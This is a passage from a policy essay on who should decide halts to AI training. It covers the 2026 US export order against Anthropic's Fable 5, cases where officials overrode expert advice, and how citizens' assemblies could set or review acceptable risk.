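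Neither ground clearly covers a model that people use over the internet. The law firm notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

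The department did not publish the letter at the time, so other companies had to rely on press accounts, which differed. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts may be right, because Lutnick could have named a danger without offering evidence that these models posed it.

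The two sides also disagree about whether the order was avoidable. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. Another official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

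Anthropic says the government had approved the release of Fable 5, and a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence the company received as verbal and limited to a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It objected to how the government made the decision, but said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

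Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same attack code. If so, Amazon's result was a poor reason to single out Fable 5. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also don't address the British team's work, which sounds more worrying.

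On 26 June Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the order entirely. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's own scientists had confidence in the safeguards Fable 5 had on the day of the order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

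Neither Congress nor a court examined the order while it was in force. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick which evaluations he had relied on, who had carried them out, whether other models had the same abilities and what would persuade him to lift the order. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), set a deadline of 26 June for his answers. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once it had access again, so no judge ruled on whether the order was legal.

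The order stopped access to finished models but did not restrict training. Anthropic could have kept training their successors, although its foreign staff lost the use of both models. Export law is also poorly suited to halting training, because an American company that trains a model in its own data centre with American staff may not be transferring anything to a foreigner. A Commerce Department rule that took effect in November comes closer to restricting training. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it restricts sales of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But the rule is aimed at foreign rivals, and it formally removes an earlier control on the weights of AI models.

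An expert panel would struggle to act as quickly as this order, which took about a day from the first phone call to the shutdown. That speed would be valuable if a model were about to cause serious harm. But even in an emergency, a panel could have recorded what it tested and compared Fable 5 with other models. That comparison might have undermined Amazon's result.

### Findings that lead to action

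The US Clean Air Act contains something close to a halt trigger for pollution. If the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges that a pollutant from new cars contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare, the agency must regulate it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases count as pollutants under the Act. It also ruled that the agency couldn't use policy reasons unrelated to the law to avoid deciding whether they are dangerous.

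Scientific assessments by the IPCC and American bodies had already concluded that greenhouse gases were warming the climate and would harm people. The EPA's staff agreed, and in December 2007 the agency emailed its draft finding to the White House. Officials there refused to open the email, The New York Times reported the following year. That was enough to stop the finding, because it needed approval from political officials. In 2009 Lisa Jackson, who ran the agency under President Obama, signed a new version. Limits on emissions from cars followed in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

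In February 2026 Lee Zeldin, President Trump's head of the EPA, repealed the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle limits that depended on it. A few months earlier, the US National Academies of Sciences had concluded that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger since 2009. Zeldin's original proposal questioned the science, drawing on a report by five researchers whom the Energy Secretary had chosen. The final repeal relied mainly on a legal argument instead, that the Clean Air Act does not let the agency regulate cars because of global climate change. Health and environmental groups sued.

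Zeldin therefore removed the consequences of a scientific finding without having to refute it. A government could do the same with a halt treaty by accepting that a model can break into hospital networks but denying that the treaty covers that kind of training run. But Zeldin's override was more accountable than the order against Anthropic because the agency published a proposal, took comments and gave reasons that a court can examine.

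The World Health Organization (WHO) faced the opposite disagreement over mpox, a viral disease that spread to dozens of new countries in 2022. Its rules let the Director-General declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of outside experts. The committee advised against a declaration in June. When it met again on 21 July, nine members were against a declaration and six were for it, according to Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. Those against pointed out that the disease was rarely severe and was spreading mostly among men who had sex with men, who might face stigma.

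Tedros declared the emergency two days later, when WHO had counted more than 16,000 cases and five deaths. It was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. The rules required him to consider the committee's advice, the evidence and the risk of international spread, but he did not have to follow the advice. He said the outbreak was spreading quickly in new ways that scientists understood too little.

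Tedros may have accepted the majority's facts and still had good reason to overrule it. A WHO emergency mainly brings attention, money and advice that countries are free to ignore, so a needless declaration does limited harm, and a small chance of a serious epidemic is enough to justify one. Cases fell in the following months, and Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, by which time WHO had counted about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. The fall in cases doesn't show he was right, since infections might have fallen anyway as vaccines arrived and people at risk changed their behaviour.

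### Overrides in both directions

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, an organisation of governments, voted to end all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, although its Scientific Committee had not recommended a ban. The Commission already protected depleted stocks and allowed hunting of those plentiful enough, based on the committee's estimates. Supporters of the ban argued that the estimates were too uncertain to rely on, and the committee's members often disagreed about them.

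The whaling ban needed three-quarters of the votes cast, and it passed by 25 to 7, or 78%, with five abstentions. If the five abstaining countries had voted no, it would have received 68% and failed. The whaling treaty also lets a country exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within a set period. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, although Japan and Peru later withdrew their objections.

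The Commission had promised to review the ban by 1990. In the early 1990s the Scientific Committee developed a cautious new method for calculating safe catches and recommended it unanimously, but governments did not use it to reopen whaling. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. Norway resumed commercial whaling that year under its objection to the ban, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling too.

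Defenders of the ban can say that they no longer wanted any whaling, however many whales there were. That is a legitimate value judgment, but the treaty requires catch rules to be based on scientific findings, so governments had a reason to present it as a decision about evidence. The promise of a review had no effect, because lifting the ban takes the same three-quarters majority as imposing it. A country that stopped AI training because of scientific uncertainty might find that its partners wanted the halt to continue after the uncertainty was resolved.

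European governments have usually set fishing quotas above the level scientists advised. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a scientific body, advises how much of each stock boats can safely catch. The European Commission then proposes quotas, and national fisheries ministers set most of them by qualified majority. *Landing the Blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016) compared the quotas with the advice for 2001 to 2015. Ministers exceeded the advice for about seven in every ten quotas, and quotas were on average about 20% above it, though the excess shrank over the period. An earlier study by Bethan O'Leary and colleagues, covering 1987 to 2011, found that ministers had exceeded the advice in 68% of decisions.

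For 2003, scientists advised closing the North Sea cod fishery, but ministers allowed a catch of 27,300 tonnes and set the same quota for each of the next two years. The stock sank to its lowest level around 2006 before partly recovering. An average of the percentages by which quotas exceeded scientific advice can hide the worst cases, such as this one, because no percentage can be calculated when the recommended catch is zero.

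Ministers have a partial defence, because cod swim with haddock and whiting, so a zero quota for cod can close healthy fisheries. But each minister also answers to a fishing industry at home, while the harm from a depleted stock comes later and is shared by everyone. The commitment argument attributes the same lopsided incentive to officials deciding on AI training, and in fisheries it seems to have operated year after year. The 70% figure still can't be used to predict how often governments would override a halt, which would be much rarer than a yearly quota and might cost one company more than anyone else.

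The European Union changed its law in 2013 to require sustainable catches for all fish stocks by 2020. Since the reform began, ministers have exceeded scientific advice on catch limits by smaller margins, although the average excess was already falling. Writing a goal into law probably helps, even when politicians keep the final vote.

In the United States, a cabinet secretary overruled the country's drug regulator on emergency contraception. Plan B One-Step is a pill that can prevent pregnancy if a woman takes it soon after sex. In 2011, women aged 17 and over could buy it without a prescription, and the manufacturer asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to remove the age limit. The agency's scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that younger teenagers could use the pill safely and correctly, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed.

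On 7 December 2011 Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, ordered Hamburg to reject the application. She could do this because the law gives authority over drugs to the Secretary, who delegates it to the FDA. No Secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on such a decision before. Sebelius wrote that about 10% of girls can become pregnant by age 11, and that the manufacturer's studies did not include girls that young.

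Sebelius gave a scientific reason for her decision, but President Obama defended it the next day partly as the father of two daughters. He worried, as many parents would have, that young girls could buy the pill as easily as sweets. If that was the real reason, Sebelius could have openly defended the decision as a judgment about values. Because she cited the evidence instead, she had to meet a scientific standard. In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called her action politically motivated and scientifically unjustified and ordered the agency to make the pill available without restriction. The government dropped its appeal, and the FDA removed the age limit for Plan B One-Step in June 2013, 18 months after the override.

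The case suggests that a duty to give reasons can work, provided someone outside the government can enforce it. A halt treaty would have to let both developers and people endangered by a training run, or someone acting for those people, bring a case.

### A board that Congress abolished before it met

The Independent Payment Advisory Board is the closest American health policy has come to a reversed vote on expert proposals. President Obama's health care law created it in 2010 to control spending on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The President would nominate its 15 members and the Senate would confirm them.

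Each year Medicare's chief actuary would forecast how fast spending per patient was growing. If the forecast exceeded a target set in the law, the board had to propose cuts, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services had to carry them out unless Congress passed other measures. If the board failed to make a proposal, the Secretary had to write one, so leaving the board's seats empty would not have stopped the cuts.

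Congress had barred the board from proposing to ration care, raise patients' premiums or reduce their benefits, so the board would mostly have cut payments to doctors, insurers and drug companies. Opponents still called it a death panel. Doctors' groups objected to losing money, and members of both parties objected to handing over decisions they thought belonged to Congress.

Medicare spending grew more slowly than expected, and the forecasts never met the trigger while the board existed. No President nominated anyone to it. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board, and in February 2018 Congress abolished it in a budget law.

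Congress had tried to make the board hard to abolish. The original law offered one special route, a resolution that members had to introduce in January 2017 and pass by a three-fifths majority. But a legislature can usually change its own laws, and Congress passed an ordinary repeal instead. Defenders of a halt panel should expect the same, because a reversed vote doesn't prevent a majority that dislikes the panel from abolishing it.

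An international treaty would be harder to repeal, because a country would have to break or leave an agreement with other governments. That might discourage a sudden reversal during a halt. But the board's opponents abolished it before it had caused anyone a loss. A halt panel would face its strongest opposition after its first ruling, and it would be better able to withstand that opposition if the public already understood its work and had helped decide its purpose.

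## What citizens' assemblies could decide about a halt

The public could help decide what a halt panel is for, and later check the panel's work, through a mini-public. A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and report, and a citizens' assembly is a large one. The assembly's members aren't elected either, so people could still ask why everyone else should accept its decisions.

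### How a mini-public works

Organisers invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a panel that meets quotas for age, sex, region and education, so that it roughly matches the population. As *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains, the lottery picks a whole panel at once. Software gives each panel that meets the quotas a probability of being drawn, and organisers can set these probabilities to keep the volunteers' chances of a seat fairly equal.

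Members read briefing materials that people on different sides of the issue have checked for balance. They question experts and then talk in small groups, where trained facilitators stop a few confident speakers from taking over. Members then draft recommendations, vote on them and publish a report. A citizens' jury of about 20 people may do this in a few days, while an assembly of 100 or more usually needs several weekends.

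An opinion poll also uses a random sample, but it records what people think before they have learned much. In a referendum everyone can vote, but nobody has to hear the evidence first. Trial jurors hear evidence, but courts remove people likely to be biased and don't try to match the population. A jury's verdict is binding, whereas a mini-public usually only advises.

### The luck of the draw

A lottery can misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose 55% of the public would back a halt and organisers draw 100 members at random. On average 55 of them would back it, but the number in any one draw typically differs from that by about five. The chance that fewer than half the members support the halt before deliberating is about 13%. The table gives this probability for other panel sizes and for a public that is less closely divided.

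| Members | If 55% of the public back a halt | If 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21% | 7% |
| 100 | 13% | 2% |
| 400 | 2% | Almost never |

Forty people sat on an assembly about AI in French-speaking Switzerland, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Larger panels cost more and leave each member less time to speak, so requiring a large majority may be a better way to guard against a chance result. If the public were evenly split, the chance of two-thirds of 100 random members backing a halt would be less than one in a thousand. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, wants members to look for common ground shared by a supermajority.

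Refusals are a bigger problem, because enlarging the panel doesn't fix them. In a symposium on Hélène Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, the political scientist Christopher Achen wrote that 80% of the people drawn in Iceland refused, as did more than 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. In several of these assemblies, highly educated people held more than twice their proportional share of the seats.

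Suppose 45% of the public want a halt, and 10% of them accept an invitation to an assembly, compared with 5% of everyone else. Supporters would then make up about 62% of the volunteers. Landemore replied that quotas, pay and childcare reduce such distortions, and that elected parliaments are far less representative than assemblies. She is probably right about parliaments, but quotas for age or education would not correct the imbalance in this example unless they also covered people's opinions about AI.

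### Setting the acceptable risk in advance

A citizens' assembly could set the acceptable level of risk beforehand, review a halt ruling soon after the panel makes it, or advise on when to lift a halt.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well placed to judge how much risk a society will bear, and to set limits within which officials can act quickly in an emergency. For a halt, the main question would be how many needless halts people would accept to avoid one missed danger, since that ratio determines how sure scientists must be of a danger before halting training. Members could spend a year on this question, before anyone knew whose training run the answer would stop. They wouldn't need secret test results, because they could work through hypothetical cases, such as weighing a 5% chance that a model could shut down hospitals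 against a six-month delay to new drugs.

The organisers would have to decide how to combine the answers. If 99 members said 20 needless halts and one said a million, the average would be about 10,000, which would mean stopping any run with more than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. The median would still be 20, so the threshold would be about 5%. The median is the better choice, because one extreme answer can't move it far.

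People may also change their minds about the ratio after a real incident. Drawing a new assembly every two or three years would keep the ratio up to date without letting anyone change it during a crisis.

### Reviewing a halt ruling

A review has to happen quickly, but organisers need months to recruit and brief an assembly. France's citizens' convention on climate met for seven long weekends, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. The essay, which favours giving assemblies a role in overseeing AI, argues that panels can reconvene very quickly, but this would help only if a panel already existed when the ruling came.

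A treaty could therefore keep a standing pool of perhaps 500 citizens who have already learned how AI testing works, and draw 100 of them by lot after each ruling. The late draw would also make it harder for companies to know whom to lobby. In Mansbridge's symposium, Daniela Cammack describes how ancient Athens staffed its courts in a similar way, with volunteers entering a daily lottery to sit as judges on panels of several hundred. Even with such a pool, a review would probably take two or three weeks, and the halt would have to stay in force until it ended.

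The reviewers would need a narrow question. Ethan Leib, a law professor who also wrote in the symposium, thinks citizens, like jurors, may do better with tightly structured questions than with open-ended policy. The reviewers could ask whether the panel followed its published methods and applied the agreed risk level, and whether a lesser measure would have been enough. Xiyue would not ask citizens to diagnose a technical incident, because diagnosis takes speed and specialist knowledge, and sharing the evidence could be dangerous.

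Secrecy would still be a problem. If each of 100 citizens reviewing a dangerous test result had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Vetted specialists could check the full evidence for the citizens, but the citizens would then be trusting another group of experts.

### Advising on when to lift a halt

If a halt lasts for months, there is time for a full assembly, and organisers could start recruiting members on the day the halt begins. Members would mostly need to know which safeguards had changed. They could discuss that without learning how to make a weapon, although a company would still have to keep some details of its security secret.

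An assembly could also measure the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires before its proposed ban ends. The political scientist James Fishkin's Deliberative Poll would be a good method. A random sample of people answers the same questions before and after hearing the evidence, and they don't have to agree on a recommendation. Governments could then see whether support for resuming training had grown or shrunk as people learned more.

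An assembly that met during a halt would be under much more pressure than one that met beforehand, because the halted company would be losing money and campaigners on both sides would know the date of the vote. Citizens should not be able to end a halt on their own if scientists still think the safeguards are inadequate.

### Which countries' citizens

A dangerous model could harm people everywhere, so a purely American or Chinese assembly would leave out most of those at risk. The European Union's 2021–22 Conference on the Future of Europe, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, offers some precedent for a cross-border assembly (essay in Fortune, 2023). Patel and Wilson wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (March 2025) that a global assembly was being set up, at first to discuss climate change.

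If a global assembly allocated 100 seats by population, India would get about 18, China 17 and the United States four, while Britain would average less than one. The US government would be unlikely to let such a body review a halt on an American training run. Organisers would also need the Chinese government's permission to invite Chinese citizens, who might not feel free to disagree with it.

Separate national assemblies that used the same briefing and questions would be easier to organise. If the American assembly tolerated fewer needless halts than the Chinese one, governments would still have to negotiate a common figure, but each would know what its own informed citizens thought.

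In her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore worries that a global assembly would come too late. She proposes starting with a consultation through AI chatbots, which could produce draft principles within months. Live online discussions with AI facilitators would follow, and then local and national assemblies that fed into a global one, with the United Nations as the natural convener. The result would not be legally binding, but she hopes that ignoring it would damage governments' reputations.

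The chatbots are the weak point in Landemore's plan when the subject is a halt, because a company's own model would be summarising the public's views on stopping that company. Landemore admits that a few laboratories would control the models and that the models' values can be more extreme than the average person's. She suggests using several models that check one another, but their owners might all dislike halts.

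### Whether everyone else should accept the result

According to a review in Democracy Journal, Landemore argues in her 2026 book *Politics Without Politicians* that randomly selected citizens should take over political decisions from elected officials, because a random group has preferences closer to the public's and draws on more varied information. But she also told her critics in the symposium that the whole system needs occasional referendums to be legitimate. Even on her view, then, an assembly that halted AI training would need authorisation from a wider vote at some point.

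In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objected to proposals of this kind because, if an assembly has the final word, everyone else has to defer blindly to a group they did not choose. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, an essay on the book, notes that she makes the same complaint about deferring to experts. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, her reply to critics from the same year, says that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. A voter who knows nothing about AI can follow a campaign group that shares her values without deferring blindly, but she can't know that the majority of a random panel shares them.

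*Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) sets out a dilemma for people who want assemblies to have binding power. If they argue that assemblies make better decisions because their members are well informed, then specialists, or a panel with the biased members removed, might do better still. If they argue that the members deserve power because they are like everyone else, then deliberation weakens that argument, since the members' opinions become less like the public's as they learn more. If deliberation didn't change their opinions, an ordinary poll would do.

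Lafont's claim about blind deference is too strong in one respect. Suppose an assembly that mirrors the country splits 70 to 30 against a halt. A citizen who has no idea which side she would have taken has about a 70% chance of agreeing with the majority, which is some reason to trust it. Lafont accepted a similar point from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that people don't defer blindly to majority rule if they follow it because it is the rule most likely to give them what they want. Her objection is stronger for citizens who already know their values. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify a risk of extinction, for example, can often guess that she would have been in the minority.

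By Lafont's definition, a voter who accepts an expert finding that a model broke into a test network is hardly deferring blindly, because people with very different values would reach the same answer if they saw the evidence. The complaint about blind deference therefore applies much more to whoever decides how much risk is acceptable, whether they are scientists or citizens chosen by lot.

*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public could examine the first chamber's proposals before they became law. Under a halt treaty, an assembly could similarly send its proposed risk level to national parliaments.

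### Prompting a debate or a vote

Lafont would keep mini-publics but use them to start public debates, and several of the uses she describes suit halts. When an assembly disagrees with majority opinion, people who hold the minority view can use its report to challenge the majority. When the assembly and the public agree but policy differs, the report makes it harder for a government to say that voters don't understand the subject. An assembly can also identify the choices people need to know about where the public often has no opinion yet, as with new technologies and international agreements, and a treaty on halting AI training would involve both.

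Assemblies that only advise are easy to ignore, and Fishkin worries that they would amount to "mere talk". To prevent this, a treaty could require parliaments to hold a recorded vote on an assembly's report within, say, 60 days. A referendum would be too slow for reviewing a ruling and would make most sense for setting the acceptable level of risk or ending a long halt.

Lafont also allows that assemblies might share power with institutions that already operate without direct votes, such as courts. She thinks this may make the system no more democratic, but no less so either. This is a good argument for letting citizens review an expert panel, since they would be limiting the power of people who are also unelected. An assembly that could overrule a parliament would be much harder to defend on her terms.

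### When experts brief the people who check them

An assembly that reviews scientists has to learn from scientists, who can influence the result by choosing which facts and options to explain. Research that *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites found that elites can't easily manipulate mini-publics through how they frame an issue. Landemore adds that deliberation increased participants' knowledge of the evidence in a randomised experiment. But Achen points out that the two moral questions on which Irish assemblies succeeded were easy to understand and had long been debated. Most people have no experience of AI testing to help them judge what an expert tells them.

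The halt panel should not write the briefing for a citizens' assembly that reviews its ruling. Developers and their critics could each choose some of the witnesses, and assembly members could call others. Organisers should publish the briefing so that outsiders can check it for omissions.

For a question as important as how much risk is acceptable, organisers could also run two assemblies at once, each briefed by a different team of experts. If each had 100 members, chance alone could easily produce a gap of several percentage points between their votes. Chance would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 14 points, so organisers would then have reason to suspect that differences between the briefings had caused it, although one very persuasive member could also do so.

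## What citizens' panels did when asked whether to stop a technology

Governments have asked ordinary citizens whether a disputed technology should go ahead. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a board of residents examined genetic research that the city had suspended. In South Korea, a panel voted on two unfinished nuclear reactors, and in South Australia, a jury considered a plan to import nuclear waste.

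| | Cambridge, 1976–77 | South Korea, 2017 | South Australia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight voting residents, picked by the city manager | 471 people, chosen by lot | About 350 people, chosen by lot from volunteers |
| Main briefing | The federal safety guidelines and papers from both sides | A 70-page book, part neutral and part written by each side | An official inquiry's report, plus witnesses |
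| Verdict | Resume, with extra safeguards (unanimous) | Resume (59.5%) | Reject (about two-thirds) |
| Official response | Made it law | Resumed construction | Dropped the plan months later |

### Genetic research in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, often inside the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, critics feared that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory and spread a new disease. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for the research it funded, which ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and some of its biologists objected. After two hearings, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current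 Opinion*. With extensions, it lasted about seven months.

The council also wanted a review board. In a letter to councillors (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained that he had decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because scientists themselves disagreed, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find any who knew the subject but had no settled view of it. He instead appointed residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a former mayor. The city's health commissioner chaired the board at first, but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

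Sullivan gave the members the NIH guidelines and material from both sides. They could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and, with his approval, hire consultants. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. Sheldon Krimsky, a member who taught at Tufts, wrote afterwards that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and theory instead of data. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in ordinary laboratories.

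In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with some additions. The most important required every P3 experiment to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Members had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board by then, told the Crimson that the requirement added a precaution with little trouble for the researcher (Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*).

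The Economist's *One city's concern*, published that February, reported the board's conclusion that neither the risks nor the advantages of the research were properly known. But the safeguards were cheap, so members could choose them without settling the scientific dispute. It would be harder to choose a long, costly halt to AI training without settling the dispute over its risks.

In February the council made almost all the recommendations law. The ordinance banned P4 research and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. Some scientists resented the ordinance. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that it forbade work he wanted to do that the NIH allowed (quoted in Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*).

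Two scientists who disagreed about the research both praised the board, which is better evidence of its competence than Krimsky's own account. George Wald opposed the research but thought members had educated themselves successfully and shown sober judgement. Matthew Meselson supported the research and was also impressed, although he thought the rules for P3 laboratories would have been strict enough for P4 experiments.

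It is harder to say whether the board was right. Cambridge Day (2026) reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or elsewhere. That supports the decision to let research resume but doesn't show that the extra safeguards were needed, since most other places had weaker rules. No one recorded what members thought at the start, so their unanimity doesn't show how much the testimony changed their views.

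The city had also asked the board only about public health, and the board wrote that the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering were outside its assignment. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, thinks the debate neglected deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. If officials asked an AI panel only about accidents, it could miss deliberate misuse too.

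Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, admired the board but warned that its success depended on the officials who chose it. Sullivan seems to have wanted an open-minded board, but he could have packed it, which is much harder to do when members are chosen by lottery.

### Two reactors in South Korea

President Moon Jae-in promised in his 2017 campaign to stop construction of two reactors, Shin Kori 5 and 6, which were nearly 30% complete. After he took office, the company building them suspended work for three months while a government-appointed committee consulted the public. The company expected the delay to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

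The committee interviewed 20,006 people by telephone and then chose 500, matching them to the survey by sex, age and opinion about the reactors. Matching by opinion guards against the volunteer bias that can distort a lottery. Of the 500, 478 came to an introductory session in September, and 471 of them voted after a three-day meeting in October.

Both sides helped to write the briefing book. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, it had 70 pages and four chapters. The committee wrote the first two, on the procedure and on nuclear power in Korea, and major organisations on each side wrote one of the other two. Members also heard competing experts, questioned them and talked in small groups.

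The committee measured opinions as the process went on, so this is the only one of the three cases that shows how they moved.

| | Resume | Abandon | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Final vote, when members had to choose | 59.5% | 40.5% | None |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by 23 points, but the panel probably did more to help undecided people reach a view than to change the minds of people who had one. Among people who had an opinion in the first survey, 57% already wanted to resume construction, and the final figure was only about two and a half points higher. Some members may still have switched sides in each direction and cancelled one another out.

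VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors* reports a margin of error of 3.6 points. The panel favored resuming construction by 19 points, a gap too wide to be explained by chance in who was selected. A poll that left out undecided people would have favored the same side, but it would have ignored more than a third of the public.

Moon accepted the recommendation within days. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes him thanking the committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people" and asking supporters of his pledge to respect the outcome. He kept his wider policy of moving away from nuclear power, and just over half the panel had also said they wanted the country to rely on it less. That answer deserves less weight than the vote on the reactors, because the panel had spent most of its time on the reactors.

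It is impressive that President Moon gave up a campaign promise because citizens voted against it, but the promise would have been expensive to keep, and the panel gave him a respectable way out of it. A harder test would be a panel telling a government to stop a project that the government badly wanted to continue.

### Nuclear waste in South Australia

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, favoured storing other countries' nuclear waste in South Australia for payment. Kevin Scarce, a former state governor, led the inquiry with the help of specialist advisers. The plan covered 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, according to *South Australian Citizens' Jury Rejects International Nuclear Waste Dump Plan* (Green, 2016).

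The government first asked a jury of 50 people which parts of the commission's report everyone needed to discuss, and then held more than 200 public sessions across the state. It then asked a larger jury of about 350 under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the idea. The jurors' starting point and most important document was the report of a commission that favoured the plan. They also heard from environmental groups, Aboriginal representatives, and safety and economics experts, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*.

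After six days spread over three weekends, two-thirds of the jurors rejected the plan to store nuclear waste "under any circumstances". In their 50-page report, they raised economics, safety, a lack of trust and the absence of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people, according to The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016). Jurors could have accepted everything the commission wrote about rock and radiation and still voted no because they distrusted the government or objected to the lack of consent.

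Both sides doubted that the exercise was fair. Green, an anti-nuclear campaigner, called the jury part of the government's attempt to manufacture support. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, published before the final weekend, objected that the organisers had weighted the jury towards people who opted in. If the public had been evenly split but opponents had been twice as likely as supporters to volunteer, the jury would have been two-thirds opposed before it heard any evidence. The verdict alone doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show what jurors thought when they arrived.

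The premier, Jay Weatherill, did not accept the verdict at once, saying that the debate was not over and that he had to consider the whole community's views. The following week the leader of the opposition declared the plan dead. In 2017, after months of uncertainty, Weatherill also called it dead, according to an article reposted by the activist site linksunten. The jury hurt the plan, but a project that would last for generations also needed the support of both main parties, so it is hard to say whether the jury alone could have stopped it.

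### Citizens' panels on AI

Citizens' panels on AI have mostly discussed how people should use it. In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center held a 40-member Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva, and it also surveyed 734 residents of the region. The assembly's members drew up 20 proposals, which EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes as centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The organisers hope the proposals will guide policymakers, but nobody has to adopt them. "Human control" could include the power to stop a training run, but the term doesn't specify whether a minister, a company or a scientist should have that power.

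In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought 99 people together for a day. The university called this a stakeholder assembly, so it may not have chosen the 99 people by lot. Its *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that participants made recommendations to the Scottish and British governments on skills, national infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight, including one to hold a citizens' assembly on AI.

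Two earlier exercises were larger or more ambitious. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, its government asked 60 randomly selected residents for their views on AI's future in Europe. Their conclusions were advisory, and the EU had already negotiated its AI Act. In October 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, and most supported letting a chatbot use someone's past conversations to improve its answers if the company told users.

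These four exercises provide almost no evidence about what ordinary people would decide about a halt, though they show that organisers can bring people together to discuss AI, even in several countries at once. The Edinburgh recommendations and the published themes of the Swiss proposals don't include stopping training, and Meta's questions were about its products. The Belgian question was broad enough for members to raise a halt, but they did not have to choose between continuing and stopping. Other panels may have faced that choice or discussed who should order a halt.

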